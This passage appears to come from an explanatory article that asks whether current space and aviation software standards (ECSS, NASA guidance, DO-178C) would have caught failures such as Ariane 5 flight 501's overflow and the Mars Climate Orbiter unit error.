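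For the most critical software, ECSS requires tests to cover 100% of the statements and decisions in the source code, but this requirement is weaker than it looks. The four-line example contains no decisions, so one test at 10 metres per second achieves full coverage. Coverage measures which lines have run, and the line that failed on flight 501 had run on every Ariane 4 flight.

The required tests of out-of-range inputs may not expose the fault either. If the specification gives a velocity range of 0 to 20, then 21 is out of range, but the result is at most 9,200 and does not overflow. A test would need a velocity almost four times the specified maximum to cause an overflow.

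The requirement that code cannot cause run-time errors is much stronger, because tests alone can rarely establish it. ECSS also requires suppliers to verify the robustness of source code, with the stated aim of using static analysis to find errors that are hard to detect at run time. However, the specific check for overflow protection is only advice, and it is easy to miss because the requirement refers readers to the wrong annex for examples of code checks. It cites Annex T, which covers maintenance plans, but the checks are in Annex U.

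### Would the current rules have stopped flight 501?

Several current requirements address decisions that the Ariane 5 partners made. ECSS requires that after any change in the environment in which critical software operates, such as a new trajectory, the need for more verification be analysed. But this requirement calls only for an analysis, and a team convinced that BH had a large margin could have concluded that no more verification was needed.

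Another rule applies when a less critical software component can cause a more critical one to fail. If the design cannot prevent this, both components must meet the standard for the more critical one. On Ariane 5, the alignment function had no purpose after lift-off, but an error in it stopped the attitude calculation. Under this rule, the project would have had to separate the two functions or hold alignment to the same standard as the attitude calculation.

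Under the engineering standard, a supplier must also identify the requirements it cannot test in its own environment and ask the customer to validate them on the complete system. This works only for conditions that appear in the requirements, and the Ariane 5 partners had left the trajectory out of theirs.

ECSS requires suppliers to specify, in a joint hardware and software analysis, how the software behaves after each hardware failure, and to verify that it reacts correctly. This requirement is weak on healthy sensors that give bad readings. A saturated gyroscope, for example, has not failed, so unless someone adds saturation to the list of failures, a project could meet the requirement and still mishandle saturation, as Schiaparelli did.

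NASA's handbook advises engineers to reject inputs outside the specified range, but this can discard good data, as happened on Hakuto-R. Its advice to document fallback actions for bad inputs is more useful.

### Robustness tests for airliners

The main document for airliner software is DO-178C, which the US standards organisation RTCA published in 2011. Regulators accept it as one way of showing that software meets their rules, so it is formally guidance, but most manufacturers follow it.

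DO-178C separates normal tests from robustness tests, which examine how software responds to abnormal inputs and conditions. Robustness tests include invalid values of variables, abnormal start-ups and likely failures in incoming data. For functions that depend on time, such as the filters and integrators in inertial software, they also check the protection against arithmetic overflow. DO-178C also covers software that a manufacturer moves to a different aircraft or application.

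These tests still start from the software's requirements. The requirements for the 777's inertial unit did not describe the sequence of events that upset flight 124, and the unit could have passed robustness tests of each event separately.

### Which accidents shaped the rules?

The recommendations ESA published after flight 501 applied to the Ariane 5 programme. They included a review of the test coverage of existing equipment and a team to write a stricter procedure for qualifying software. The ECSS rules on reuse cover similar issues, but that does not show that they came from this accident. Slides from the working group on the 2025 revision (ECSS, 2022) list better verification of source code as one of its aims.

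NASA's guidance on safety-critical software cites the Mars Climate Orbiter, which the agency lost in 1999 because one program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds while another expected newton-seconds, making the values wrong by a factor of about 4.4. An interval analysis would not have found this mistake if both sets of numbers fitted their formats, because an interval records a number's size but not its unit. NASA concluded from the loss that formal reviews and tests should include units.
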